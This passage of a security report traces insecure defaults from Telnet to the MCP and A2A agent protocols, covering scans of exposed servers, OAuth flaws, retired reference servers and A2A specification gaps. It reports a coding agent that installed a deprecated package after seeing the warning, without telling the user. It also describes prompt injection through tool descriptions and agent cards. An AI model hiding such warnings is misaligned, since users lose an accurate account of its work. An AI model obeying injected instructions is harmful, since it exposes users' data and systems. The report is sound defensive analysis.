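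The early warning is the weakest part of the filter explanation. According to Josefsson's advisory, Neushwaistein reported the flaw five days after the drop, so someone else would have had to know about it first. Other details also fit the explanation poorly. Vultr, itself a cloud company, was among the networks that went silent, and the count rose back to 806,000 on January 28 before falling to 191,000 two days later. hrbrmstr and Orbie suggested that the filter might be intermittent, or that some scanners were using routes it did not cover.

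Terrace Networks disputed the explanation the day after GreyNoise published it, in a post called *Reports of Telnet's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*. According to the summary in *News about Telnet*, Terrace was still receiving Telnet traffic, with source addresses that could not have been forged, from networks where GreyNoise had recorded a 100% drop. Terrace found no evidence that the core networks had blocked Telnet. It suspected that the drop was a measurement artifact or that attackers had learned to avoid GreyNoise's sensors, but said that nobody could determine the cause without GreyNoise's internal data.

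Far fewer Telnet sessions reached GreyNoise, but its data don't show why. The data also provide almost no information about how many people or devices use Telnet, because sensors mostly attract scanners. A few busy operators could change the total substantially by changing their target lists. Terrace's data rule out a complete block on Telnet traffic leaving the networks in question, but a filter on only some routes could have stopped traffic to GreyNoise while letting it reach Terrace.

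Terrace's account seems more likely. Shadowserver still found almost 800,000 Telnet servers twelve days after the drop, and scanners in the Japanese data for that quarter still tried port 23 more than any other. A partial filter remains possible, since blocking by providers did reduce the number of reachable Telnet servers after Mirai. But a filter would only have made these servers harder to reach from some places, while the devices kept running Telnet.

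### Passwords on SSH servers

Some operators who moved to SSH still allowed password logins, one of the habits that had made Telnet dangerous. *Measuring the Prevalence of the Password Authentication Vulnerability in SSH*, a 2020 study, estimated that more than 65% of over 20 million SSH servers on the public internet accepted passwords, although SSH had offered logins with keys since 1995.

The researchers scanned the internet in November 2018 and then tried to connect to 43,945 of the machines that had responded. They offered a user name with an empty password and noted whether the server rejected that password or did not allow password logins at all. About 30,000 machines responded to this second test, so the estimate for all 20 million is extrapolated from that sample. The estimate also includes every server that would accept a password, whether or not anyone used one.

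SSH keeps these passwords from sniffers, but an impostor can still collect one from a user who accepts the wrong host key. Anyone on the internet can also try to guess one. If the estimate is right, at least 13 million SSH servers were open to password guessing, many times the number of Telnet servers that Shadowserver found in 2026. Rapid7 found that some manufacturers had replaced Telnet with SSH on their devices but kept the factory user names and passwords, which owners could not change.

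## MCP, launched without authentication and revised four times

MCP came out in November 2024, three decades after CERT warned that intruders were stealing passwords from Telnet sessions. Its first specification still did not require a remote server to check who was connecting. MCP's designers had started with servers that ran on the user's own computer, where a login adds little.

### From a local program to an internet service

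David Soria Parra, who created MCP at Anthropic with Justin Spahr-Summers, described its origins in Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026). He was tired of copying code and documents into an AI application and copying the answers out again. Connecting 5 applications to 20 sources separately would take 100 connectors, but with a shared protocol developers need only 25 implementations, one for each application and one for each source.

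The earliest version worked only with local servers. Soria Parra explained that authentication mattered little there because the server already ran with full access to the user's computer. Anyone who could run programs under the user's account could read the user's files without MCP. The main danger was the server program itself, which users had to trust like any other software they downloaded.

Cruz reports in *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?* that the published specification already included a way to run a server over HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. Developers could therefore put a server on the internet before MCP had any standard way to keep out unauthorized users.

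Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, showed that a single setting can turn a local server into a remote one. The test used DBHub, an MCP server that gives AI applications access to databases. Cruz started it with a sample employee database and used the setting to make it available over HTTP. An AI application then connected without logging in and printed the employee table. Cruz ran the test on one computer, but the same setting on a machine connected to the internet could expose a real database.

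MCP's designers chose OAuth for remote servers, but Soria Parra said it fitted MCP poorly in one respect, because it is mostly designed for applications and services that already have a relationship. MCP was supposed to let any client connect to any server. Several later revisions address problems caused by this mismatch.

### March and June 2025

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) was the first to include an authorization framework. If a server requires a login and the client has no valid token, the server refuses the request and the client opens a browser for the user to log in. The revision required every client to use PKCE, which makes an intercepted login code useless to anyone without the client's secret. It also required authorization servers to use HTTPS, which encrypts the login so that a sniffer can't read it. This was an improvement on Telnet, which never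 required encryption.

The March revision also recommended dynamic client registration. Normally, a developer registers an application with a service in advance and receives an identifier. The developer also provides a redirect address, where the service will send the user's browser with the code after a login. The developer of an MCP client can't do this for every server someone might set up. With dynamic registration, the client submits its own name and redirect address and gets an identifier immediately, without anyone's approval, so an attacker can register too.

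The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol dealt mainly with the misuse of tokens. Suppose an assistant connects to a company's file store and a stranger's weather server, and both accept tokens from the same login service. When the assistant sends the weather server a token, the stranger presents it to the file store, which hands over the user's files because it checks only that the token is genuine and unexpired.

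To prevent this, the June revision required the client to name the server it wanted a token for, and required each server to reject tokens issued for any other. Naming the server helps only if the authorization server supports it and records the name in the token. The revision also barred servers from forwarding a client's token to other services, so a server that needs data from another service must get a separate token.

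The same revision covered the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker gets a trusted program to misuse its authority. Some MCP servers act as go-betweens for another service and use a single identifier there for all their clients. That service may remember that the user approved the go-between and not ask again, even when the request comes from a client an attacker has just registered. The go-between must therefore get the user's consent for each newly registered client.

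The March revision let an MCP server issue its own tokens. Under the June revision, the MCP server only checks tokens, and an authorization server issues them. This made it easier for a company to use its existing login system as the authorization server. Each MCP server also had to publish the address of its authorization server so that clients did not have to guess it.

### November 2025 and July 2026

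The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol replaced dynamic registration as the preferred method. Under the new method, an application's identifier is a web address that its developer controls. The document at that address lists the application's name and permitted redirect addresses. The authorization server fetches the document and sends login codes only to those redirect addresses. An attacker can publish a similar document at their own address but can't add a redirect address to someone else's document.

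Parecki (2025), who contributed to the authorization rules, welcomed the change but called the method "still relatively new". The OAuth working group had adopted it only in October, so many login services were unlikely to support it yet. MCP therefore kept dynamic registration as a fallback. The new method is also less secure when the redirect address is on the user's own computer, because another program there can pose as the real application. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* recommends an extra warning in this case.

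The November revision also required clients to check that the authorization server advertised support for PKCE, and to refuse to continue if it did not. Clients already had to use PKCE, but it gave them no protection if the server ignored it. Under the revision, an application could also start with narrow permissions and ask the user for more as needed, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen token.

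The July 28, 2026 revision added a defense against mix-up attacks, which target clients that use more than one authorization server. An attacker who runs one of these servers arranges for the user to log in at an honest server while the client has the attacker's server on record for that login. The client then sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker. To prevent this, the honest server includes its own address with the code, and the client stops if that address differs from the one on record. The release candidate announcement noted that these attacks are more common in MCP because one client connects to many servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

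The check stops this attack only if the honest server sends its address, which the July revision recommends but does not require. If the address is missing and the server on record has not promised to send one, the client continues anyway. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) therefore overstates the protection when it says the check "slams the door" on this attack. MCP's maintainers expect to make the address mandatory in a later revision.

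The July revision also formally deprecated dynamic registration. According to the release announcement, the old method still works and a future version will remove it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Until an authorization server's operator turns it off, attackers can use it even if every legitimate client has moved to the new method, just as they could use SSH-1 on a server that also accepted SSH-2.

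### What the specification requires

Authorization is still optional after all four revisions. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says that servers using HTTP "should" follow its rules if they support authorization. In internet standards, "should" means that an implementer may set the recommendation aside for a good reason, whereas "must" marks an absolute requirement. The specification also says that local servers should not use these rules and should instead get any keys they need from the settings on the user's computer.

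A remote server that lets everyone in therefore complies with MCP. A server that accepts a static key goes against a recommendation but doesn't violate an absolute requirement. OAuth is mandatory only for those who choose to follow the framework, although Zhou and colleagues described it as mandatory for authentication over HTTP from March 2025.

Anyone who does follow the authorization specification must meet strict requirements. The MCP server must publish the address of its authorization server, check the token on every request, and reject any token that has expired or that was meant for another server. The client must use PKCE, name the server it wants to reach, and keep the token out of web addresses. The authorization server must use HTTPS and send codes only to redirect addresses that exactly match the registered ones.

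MCP's optional authentication is similar to Telnet's authentication option of 1993, which two programs could leave out and still have a working session. But an attacker can't make a properly configured MCP server drop its login requirement. The insecurity comes from operators, who can run a working server without setting up authentication.

There is a reasonable case for leaving authorization optional, since some of the open servers Cruz found only gave AI applications access to public documentation, where a login would have been a nuisance. But Cruz warned that an optional step is easy to miss when a developer turns a demonstration into a real service. MCP could have addressed both concerns by requiring a login on remote servers unless the operator deliberately turned it off. OpenSSH's developers took much the same approach to SSH-1 from 2010.

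### The 7,973 servers in the Fudan study

A May 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, most of whom work at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives the best available picture of how operators use these options. They searched two security search engines, FOFA and Shodan, for text typical of MCP servers. After removing duplicates, they had 28,715 candidates, each an internet address and port. They sent each candidate the message that opens an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid answer. Two researchers then checked a random sample of 100 and found one that was not an MCP server.

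Of the servers in the study, 3,233 (40.55%) had no authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29%) used static keys. The study could not cover servers behind company firewalls and may have missed some behind content delivery networks, which pass on web traffic for other sites.

Zhou and colleagues found the more than 5,000 exposed customer records while examining a random sample of the open servers, most of which looked like tests or demonstrations. The records were in a customer management system that its owner meant for internal use, and included names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the problem, and it received an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities.

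They did not state how many open servers they examined, so we can't calculate a rate from this one case. But it shows why the large share of demonstrations is only partly reassuring. If 1% of the 3,233 open servers held real data, that would be about 32 servers, and an attacker could search for them automatically.

### Flaws in 119 servers that used OAuth

The researchers also tested how safely 119 servers had set up OAuth. They found at least one flaw in every server, but the servers tested were a small and unusual part of the 2,428. Because the researchers could not automate manual registration, they started with the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic registration. They removed 387 duplicates, 32 that needed no authentication, and 7 that returned a login result without user action. They could not test another 573: 316 had strict company access controls, 207 failed to connect or run properly,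 and 50 did not actually support dynamic registration.

The 119 servers that remained were about 5% of those with OAuth. All of them used the method that MCP later deprecated, and the selection left out servers open only to a company's own staff, which may well have been better protected. The result therefore doesn't mean every MCP server with OAuth is flawed.

The most common flaw, in 114 of the 119 servers, was that anyone could register a client with any redirect address. An attacker registers a client that redirects to their own website, then sends the victim a link to the real login page. The victim logs in and approves the request, and the authorization server sends the authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. PKCE does not help, because the attacker started the request and so knows the secret. The attack does require the victim's approval, but 72 of the servers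 did not show where the code would go.

On 81 servers, the researchers could leave out PKCE or use a weak form of it in which the client sends the secret itself at the start. Another 28 servers did not properly check the redirect address in a login request. The study reports 325 flaws in total, but its counts for the nine types add up to 335. The researchers confirmed each weakness with their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's. Nine of the flaws received entries in the vulnerability catalog, seven of them for open registration.

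Open registration results partly from following MCP's advice. The March and June revisions recommended dynamic registration so that unfamiliar clients could connect without a person's approval. A server that allows it without restricting redirect addresses has the flaw. Operators could have restricted those addresses, but a strict list would have shut out some of the clients that dynamic registration was meant to admit.

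OAuth is also hard to set up safely outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 OAuth providers on the wider web, which found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. Its researchers could bypass PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. The samples are too different to show that MCP is worse. But the findings suggest that moving every open server to OAuth would replace a very simple attack with harder ones, which usually need a victim's help, and would leave much security work to do.

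### Why the scans do not show a trend

Three security companies have also searched the internet for MCP servers. In July 2025, Knostic found 1,862 through Shodan and tested 119 by hand, coincidentally the same number as in the Fudan study. All 119 listed their tools without authentication. Cruz reported roughly 1,000 open servers in December 2025. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reported 12,520 services on April 28, 2026, and more than 21,000 by May 6.

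| Date | Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Knostic | Servers found through Shodan | 1,862 |
| December 2025 | Cruz | Servers open without authorization | about 1,000 |
| April 2026 | Censys | Services open without authentication | 12,520 |
| May 2026 | Censys | Servers in its dataset | over 21,000 |
| May 2026 (published) | Zhou and colleagues | Live servers, open or not | 7,973 |

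The server counts in the table differ mostly because each group searched differently and counted different things. They therefore don't show that the number of servers fell by almost half in late 2025, rose more than twentyfold by early May and then dropped again. Cruz left out every server that required authorization. To avoid testing hundreds of millions of web services, Cruz also checked only those with promising signs, such as "mcp" in the name, and tried only three common locations on each.

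Censys began collecting data on April 24, only four days before its first count, so the rise to 21,000 over the next eight days mostly reflects its scanner finding servers that were already there. Censys also counted services rather than addresses. The 12,520 services were on 8,758 addresses, one of which hosted 177.

Censys published within weeks of the Fudan study by Zhou and colleagues, but its first count of open services was almost four times the study's count of open servers. Censys used its own scanner, while the Fudan researchers relied on existing records from two search engines. Censys also reached 4,823 services that respond only to someone who knows their host name, which a search by numerical address can miss. The Fudan researchers did not date their scan, so growth in the number of servers may also explain some of the difference.

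Among the open services, Censys counted 1,056 that advertised access to databases and 687 that advertised control of a computer system. About 90 had tools with names such as "run_command". Censys never ran any of these tools, so it doesn't know how many worked. One server that appeared to expose a company's production keys was probably a decoy for attackers.

According to Censys, 89.4% of the services used the version from March 2025, which it called the latest. Two newer versions had come out by then, and only 1.7% of services reported using either. These figures are weak evidence about how quickly operators upgrade, because a server that supports several versions normally accepts the one the client proposes at the start of a connection. If the scanner proposed the March version, many servers that support newer versions would have reported it too.

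### Is MCP's installed base larger than Telnet's was?

MCP's insecure defaults might be even harder to retire than Telnet if MCP already has a larger installed base. That comparison depends on whether one counts public servers, software downloads or users.

MCP has far fewer public servers than Telnet. The highest count of public MCP servers, from Censys in May 2026, is about 21,000. In January 2026, long after most administrators had switched to SSH, Shadowserver found almost 800,000 addresses responding like Telnet servers, or about 38 for each MCP server. Nobody counted Telnet servers in the early 1990s, but the internet had about 3.9 million hosts in October 1994, and many of them ran Unix and accepted Telnet. If even 1% did, there were more public Telnet servers then than MCP servers in the Censys count. These comparisons exclude servers on private networks. They also exclude MCP's local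 servers, which could far outnumber its public ones.

Download counts are much higher. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. MCP's own announcement that day put the figure at close to half a billion. *MCP is Growing Up* (Jones, 2026) reports 22 million monthly downloads for April 2025 and 97 million for March 2026, so downloads appear to have at least quadrupled in the next four months.

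Downloads can outnumber installations, because many programming teams use systems that fetch every library again each time they test a change. A team that runs its tests 50 times a day can produce 1,500 downloads a month for one program, which may never go into use. Such systems may account for much of the rapid growth in spring 2026, and the two sources may also have counted different sets of libraries. The figures do show that many developers work with MCP, but there are no comparable figures for Telnet, because it came with the operating system and didn't have to be downloaded.

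User numbers are the best evidence for the claim. Anthropic lists more than 950 MCP servers in the directory for its Claude applications and reports that millions of people use them every day. Other companies' applications also support MCP, so the total must be higher. The number of Telnet users in 1994 is unknown, because one Unix machine could serve hundreds of people and many people on the internet never used Telnet. MCP may well have more users than Telnet had then, but the available evidence is not enough to confirm it.

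Retiring an insecure default depends less on these users than on the people who have to change something. When the operator of a popular server adds a login, thousands of users are protected at once and only have to sign in. Telnet's remaining servers are spread across devices whose owners may not know they are running it. Public MCP servers probably have far fewer operators than there are servers, since 42.6% of the services Censys found offered exactly the same tools as at least one other. Local servers are harder to fix, because each copy is on somebody's own computer and the developer's fix doesn't help until that copy is updated.

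## Retired MCP servers that coding agents still install

In July 2026, MCP's maintainers formally deprecated several features of the protocol. More than a year earlier, they had stopped maintaining some of the example servers that had introduced developers to it. Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer, still install those servers.

### Twelve months' notice for protocol features

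MCP used to retire features without a consistent procedure. The specification added a way to send several requests in one batch in March 2025, then removed it without notice in June. HTTP+SSE, an older method of carrying messages to remote servers, was labeled "deprecated" but given no end date, and developers had to ask when it would be removed. At a maintainers' meeting in March 2026, large implementers described indefinite support for old versions as "corrosive tech debt". This history comes from the Model Context Protocol proposal for a deprecation policy, which the project adopted with the July 2026 specification.

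The policy covers features of the core specification, such as messages, the methods of sending them, and the rules that programs must follow. To deprecate a feature, a contributor submits a proposal that gives the reason and explains what developers should use instead, if anything. If the Core Maintainers, who govern the specification, approve the proposal, the feature must normally stay deprecated for at least twelve months after the release of the first specification that marks it as deprecated. The Core Maintainers can then remove it while preparing a later release, without a second proposal.

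Under the Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, nothing happens automatically after twelve months, and a feature may stay deprecated for much longer. MCP's developers know only the earliest date a feature might leave the specification, whereas users in San Diego knew the date Telnet would stop working.

Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) has six entries. The maintainers can remove four of them in the first specification released on or after July 28, 2027. These are dynamic client registration, roots (which tell a server what files to work with), sampling (which lets a server use the client's language model) and logging. The other two are HTTP+SSE and an option within sampling. The maintainers gave HTTP+SSE only three more months because developers had already had over a year's notice. When the July specification came out, the maintainers had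 not yet removed anything under their deprecation policy.

They can shorten the twelve months to as little as ninety days if a feature poses an active security risk. There must be a published advisory or known attacks, and no way to make the feature safe without removing it. Dynamic registration probably would not qualify, because operators can restrict the redirect addresses, even though Zhou and colleagues found serious flaws in how servers used it.

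The July release made its largest changes without this kind of notice, removing sessions and the opening handshake between client and server. The Model Context Protocol project called this a clean break and did not intend such changes to be the norm.

Some developers may also miss the warnings. Official libraries in the top support tier must mark deprecated features in their code and should display a warning when a program uses one. But developers who write their own implementation get no warning unless they read the changelog, and those who rarely update a library could go straight from a version that predates the deprecation to one without the feature. The project also has no shared data on how many programs use each feature, so it can't easily tell who would be affected by a removal.

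After a feature is removed from the MCP specification, a library may still support it for programs that use an earlier version.

### Archived, deprecated and blocked

The policy does not cover individual servers. A server can use only current protocol features and still be unmaintained. One example is the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. It was one of the reference servers, which were published to show developers how MCP worked.

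The maintainers archived the server's source repository in May 2025. An archived repository is read-only, so people can still copy the code but nobody can add a fix. Model Context Protocol describes the archived servers as no longer actively maintained and kept only for historical reference. The archive's notice, which Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search* reproduces, also disclaims any security guarantees.

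Most developers never see this notice, because they install the server as a package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Archiving the repository does not affect the package. Its owner can separately mark it as deprecated on npm, which then displays a message during installation and removes the package from search results, but still installs it. npm's *Deprecating and undeprecating packages or package versions* strongly recommends deprecating a package over unpublishing it, which deletes it from the registry so that people who rely on it can no longer install it from there.

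Blocking is the only one of these measures that stops an installation. The registry can stop offering the package, or software on the developer's computer can refuse to install it. npm lists the Puppeteer server, *@modelcontextprotocol/server-puppeteer*, as deprecated and unsupported, but users can still install it.

Nwodo (2026) writes in *MCP Just Handed You a Deprecation Policy. Steal It*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, that companies' own MCP tools often have no retirement process either. A team adds a better tool but leaves the old one running because removing it seems risky. The person who added it then moves to another team, and agents keep calling the old tool, which may give slightly wrong answers. Nwodo recommends giving every tool an owner, a version number and, once a replacement exists, a published end date. The article draws on Nwodo's experience and has no figures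 for how common the problem is.

### The Glow Labs study

Glow Labs documented a session in which a coding agent was told to "set up a GitHub MCP". GitHub maintains its own MCP server, but the agent chose Anthropic's old reference server for GitHub, which will get no more security updates.

*AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Glow Labs, the research group at security company Glow, found this pattern in transcripts of real coding sessions. In 98% of the sessions studied, the agent appears to have taken the retired server's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. The sessions involved Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and two other Claude products, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

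Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a retired server, so the 98% does not measure how often agents do this. It could be in one request out of a thousand or in half of all requests. Training data is a plausible explanation for why agents name these servers, since the reference servers date from MCP's launch and early tutorials presumably recommended them. The transcripts can't confirm this, because they show the name an agent used but not how the model came to produce it.

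Glow also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software that blocks risky programs. It had raised $180 million by July 2026, according to *Ex-Meta founder’s Glow raises $180M for AI endpoint security* (Dina, 2026). This interest is a reason for caution about how common the installations are, but anyone can easily check the package names and archive notices.

Npm recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages in the study between July 2025 and early November 2026, or about a million a month. Five of the packages were among the registry's top 100 for MCP. As with MCP's software libraries, download counts don't show how many people use the packages, or how many installations were an agent's choice. Some downloads must come from people who set up a server before its retirement and never changed their settings. Ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/server-puppeteer*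 recorded 78,514 downloads of the Puppeteer package in one month, apparently in mid-2025, soon after the maintainers archived it.

Glow Labs found four high-severity vulnerabilities in the reference servers. The worst, in the Puppeteer server, lets an attacker run any command on the developer's computer, even if the developer has approved only web browsing. The attacker needs only a successful prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. Glow Labs reported the flaw, but the maintainers closed the report as out of scope because they no longer supported the server. As of early November, nobody had seen attackers use the flaw.

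In an earlier case in 2025, Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* described a flaw in Anthropic's retired Slack server that could leak private data through links an agent posted. It advised the server's users to assess how the flaw affected them and patch it themselves if needed.

### How this differs from an old router

Routers that still accept Telnet usually do so because the manufacturer included it years ago and the owner never turned it off. Their number should fall as they wear out, since new laptops and servers generally come with SSH instead. But a coding agent can install a retired MCP server on a new computer, because the agent may rely on text written before the server was retired. The number of installations can therefore grow after the developers have abandoned the server. The download figures don't show whether this is happening, since they don't separate new installations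 from repeated ones.

People also copy outdated package names from tutorials, but they may notice npm's warning during installation and look for something better. In one session, an agent checked npm first and got a message that the package was deprecated, then installed it anyway without telling the user.

These installations are also hard to notice afterward. Agents often start MCP servers with npx, a command that downloads a package and runs it in one step. The package never appears in the project's list of dependencies, where many security tools check for outdated software. Tools that monitor the computer record a trusted program installing a public package, which is routine. The four vulnerabilities also had no entries in the public catalog that scanners use. An internet scan like Shadowserver's wouldn't help either, because it can't reach a local server.

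### Who could stop the installations

Nadav Claude Cohen, a vulnerability researcher at Glow, told Zorz that four groups could act. The first is the companies that make agent software such as Claude Code and Cursor. Their programs could refuse to install a retired server, or at least warn the user, and could check for retired servers already installed. Cohen said this works only if every company does it, because products without these protections would stay vulnerable.

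A company that blocks retired MCP servers protects its own users immediately, just as an administrator could install SSH on a dozen machines without waiting for other sites. The company would need an up-to-date list of retired packages, however, and would have to decide what to do about people who still depend on them.

Model Context Protocol already proposes that client programs offering one-click installation of local servers show the exact command and get the user's consent before running it. This helps against a disguised malicious command, but it is less useful against a retired server. The Puppeteer package's full name begins with "@modelcontextprotocol", so even a user who reads the command carefully may well think the package is official and current.

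Model makers could update what their models know, but Cohen considers this unlikely because retraining is very expensive. They regularly train new models for other reasons, though, so cost may not be the main obstacle. A newer model will still learn from old tutorials unless its developers filter them out or teach it to prefer current information. Having agents look up documentation doesn't fully solve the problem either. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 that researchers had found unclaimed references in documentation files on 120 domains. Criminals could exploit these references if an agent followed outdated instructions.

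The package owners could patch the vulnerabilities, which Cohen called the only fix that protects people who still use these servers, but the owners have stopped maintaining them. They told Glow Labs that they would look at marking the npm package deprecated. The Puppeteer server's npm page already carried a deprecation notice, so it is unclear what this would add for that server.

The owners could also publish a last version that refuses to run and directs the user to a replacement, much as San Diego's servers refused Telnet with an explanation. This would not reach users who have specified an older version of the server, because they would continue to get that one. Model Context Protocol advises users to specify an exact version, which protects them from unexpected changes, and to change it when a security fix comes out.

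Security companies could check an agent's commands before they run and block the ones that install retired packages. They could do this without anyone else's cooperation, but it would protect only their customers. They would also need their own list of packages to block, because the vulnerability catalog does not identify the flaws in these packages.

### Langflow's automatic login

Software that still gets security fixes can keep an insecure default for a long time. Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents and workflows, logs users in automatically by default. This is convenient for someone trying it on their own computer, but on a server that other people can reach, it lets strangers in without a password, as the plus sign in Sun's hosts.equiv file did.

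Earlier fixes made Langflow's tokens expire sooner, so stolen tokens were useful for less time. But anyone could still get a new token from the server without authenticating. This anonymous access remained open until IBM's security bulletin of October 2026.

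## A2A and the risks that a secure connection does not remove

A2A had stricter login rules than MCP almost from the start. Version 0.2.1 of Google's specification, from 2025, required servers to authenticate every request, which MCP still does not require. But customer data can leak even when two A2A agents have encrypted their connection and checked each other's identity. Some of the risks come from gaps in A2A's rules that its maintainers could close, and others come from how language models process text.

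### From agent card to finished task

Before the travel-planning agent in the earlier example can ask the airline's agent to hold a seat, it fetches that agent's card, a file that lists its skills, the web address for requests and the kinds of credentials it accepts. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees A2A, agents publish their cards at the same path on every website, so a client that knows the airline's domain can find the card. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) notes that A2A has no standard directory of agents, so developers have to find or build one.

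The travel agent gets a credential, such as an OAuth token, outside A2A and includes it with every request. It then sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. The airline's agent can reply immediately or open a task, a piece of work with its own identifier. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls a task's output an artifact, which here might be a booking confirmation.

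When a task takes a long time, the travel agent can check its status periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or supply a web address where the airline's agent can send them. The airline's agent can pause the task to ask for more information or for authorization. The task ends when the airline's agent completes, rejects or cancels it, or when it fails.

A2A's designers kept each agent's tools and reasoning hidden from the other so that companies could work together without opening their systems. As a result, the travel agent can't check what happened to the data it sent.

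### What version 1.0 requires

Version 1.0 of A2A, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as the first stable specification, came out in March 2026. *A2A Protocol*, a third-party guide, quotes the rules: agents in production must use HTTPS, and servers must authenticate every request as their own cards require.

A2A says that clients "should" check the server's certificate, which links an encryption key to a web address, but does not require it. A client that skips this check still gets an encrypted connection, but possibly to an impostor, as can happen when an SSH user accepts the wrong host key.

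Signing a card is optional. The agent's operator first puts the card's contents into a standard format, so that the same contents always produce the same bytes, and then signs them with a private key. The client repeats the formatting and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the contents. HTTPS protects a card only on its way from the server to the client, but the signature stays with the card. According to the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, clients can therefore still check the signature after someone has stored the card or passed it through a directory.

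Version 0.3 already had a field for card signatures, and version 1.0 specified exactly how to create and check them. Ghumare recommends checking them above any other security measure, because an unverified card is "a URL a stranger chose for you." But a client that also accepts unsigned cards gains little from checking signatures, since an attacker who can replace the card can leave out the signature. SSH programs that still accepted SSH-1 had the same problem.

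A valid signature also doesn't show that the signer is trustworthy. Ghumare explains that the client has to decide separately whether to give work to the organization behind the key.

The specification leaves most decisions about permissions to whoever builds the agent. Servers must show clients only the tasks they are allowed to see, but *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* explains that what an authenticated client may do depends on the agent, its data and the company's policies.

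### Eleven gaps that remain when everyone follows the rules

The Fudan researchers found that many operators had set up MCP's login rules badly. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked whether A2A would be safe if nobody made such mistakes. They assumed that everyone, including the attacker, obeyed every rule in version 1.0 and used every optional safeguard, such as signed cards.

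They used language models to turn the specification into 929 formal statements, which they checked against the original text. Of these statements, 283 described states or changes of state, such as a task going from "working" to "completed". Their program combined those 283 into a map of the whole exchange, with 37 states and 76 transitions. It then searched the map for paths that broke one of the specification's security goals, such as keeping one client's data from another. A path counted only if every step was allowed and no rule, even an optional one, would have prevented it.

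Five searches produced 17 candidate gaps. An automated check rejected one, and three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They removed a duplicate and four that existing rules prevented, which left 11. Eight could expose data, five could let someone corrupt it, and three could stop agents from working (some gaps fall into more than one group).

Lotfi and colleagues reported the two most serious gaps to A2A's maintainers. One concerns contexts, which group related tasks so that an agent can remember a conversation. Each task belongs to the client that created it, but a context has no owner. Another authenticated client that knows the context's identifier can start a task in it and receive answers based on the first client's conversation. The second client's messages also become part of that conversation and can distort later answers.

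The other serious gap arises when agents delegate in a chain. Suppose a user gives a task to agent A, which delegates part of it to B, which delegates part of that to C. Each agent can identify only its direct caller. If C needs access to one of the user's accounts, its request goes back through B and A, and the user can't tell which agent made it. A dishonest B could keep any credential that passes through it and reuse it. Host trust had a similar weakness, since violet relied on daisy to report who the user was.

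Under the specification's partial solution, which Ghumare describes, credentials should go directly to the requesting agent instead of through the chain. This keeps them away from B only if the user knows which agent is asking, and A2A has no standard way to pass on that information.

A third gap is that the skills on an agent's card are the agent's own claims. A signature confirms who published them but not whether they are true, so a dishonest agent could claim to process medical bills and collect the records that other agents send it.

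The researchers described these three gaps in small mathematical models, called formal models, and used software to search for a sequence of steps that breaks a rule. For each gap, the software found an attack despite A2A's existing protections, but none after the researchers added their proposed fix. The other eight gaps depend on the researchers' reading of the specification. They did not attack any working A2A software, and some servers may already check who owns a context.

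Of the 15 candidates left after removing the duplicate, 11 were real gaps, giving the study's precision of 73.3%. The study also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with the share of real gaps found. That score requires the share to be 100%, but the reviewers judged only the candidates the program produced, so they could not know how many gaps it had missed.

A2A's designers could reply that the specification deliberately leaves some of these matters to implementers. That is a reasonable answer for contexts, since a server's operator can add an ownership check alone. It doesn't work for chains of agents, where every agent has to pass on the user's identity in a form that the others understand. The committee that runs A2A has responded to the report, and the researchers are working with it on changes to the specification.

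### Descriptions that someone else wrote

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP and A2A with two less familiar protocols. Agora lets agents agree on their own message formats by exchanging documents that describe those formats. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives each agent an identifier it can prove cryptographically without a central authority.

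The comparison identifies twelve protocol-level risks and rates their likelihood and impact when people create, run and update these systems. It sorts the threats to the four protocols into three groups: weak checks on identity and access, untrustworthy components, and failures during operation. The ratings are qualitative judgments based on earlier publications. The only experiment tested MCP and measured how often an agent connected to several servers ran a tool from the wrong one.

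Anbiaee and colleagues' account of how the protocols work points to another weakness that all four share. An agent always relies partly on a description that somebody else wrote, whether MCP's list of tools, an A2A card, an Agora document or an ANP description file. Agora is designed for agents that cooperate, much as the r-commands were designed for networks with honest administrators. ANP's identifiers can help establish who is responsible for a description, but not whether it is safe for a model to read.

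Reading a description can be enough to harm an agent. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) showed that a malicious MCP server can attack an agent before the agent uses any of its tools, because the model reads the tools' descriptions first. Ghumare describes the same danger with A2A cards, whose descriptions and example prompts can contain hidden instructions. The card's signature is still valid if its owner put those instructions there.

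### A customer record sent over a secure connection

Suppose a shop's support agent, A, is handling a complaint about a broken laptop. It uses MCP to read the customer's record, then A2A to send the record and a repair report to B, an agent at the warranty provider.

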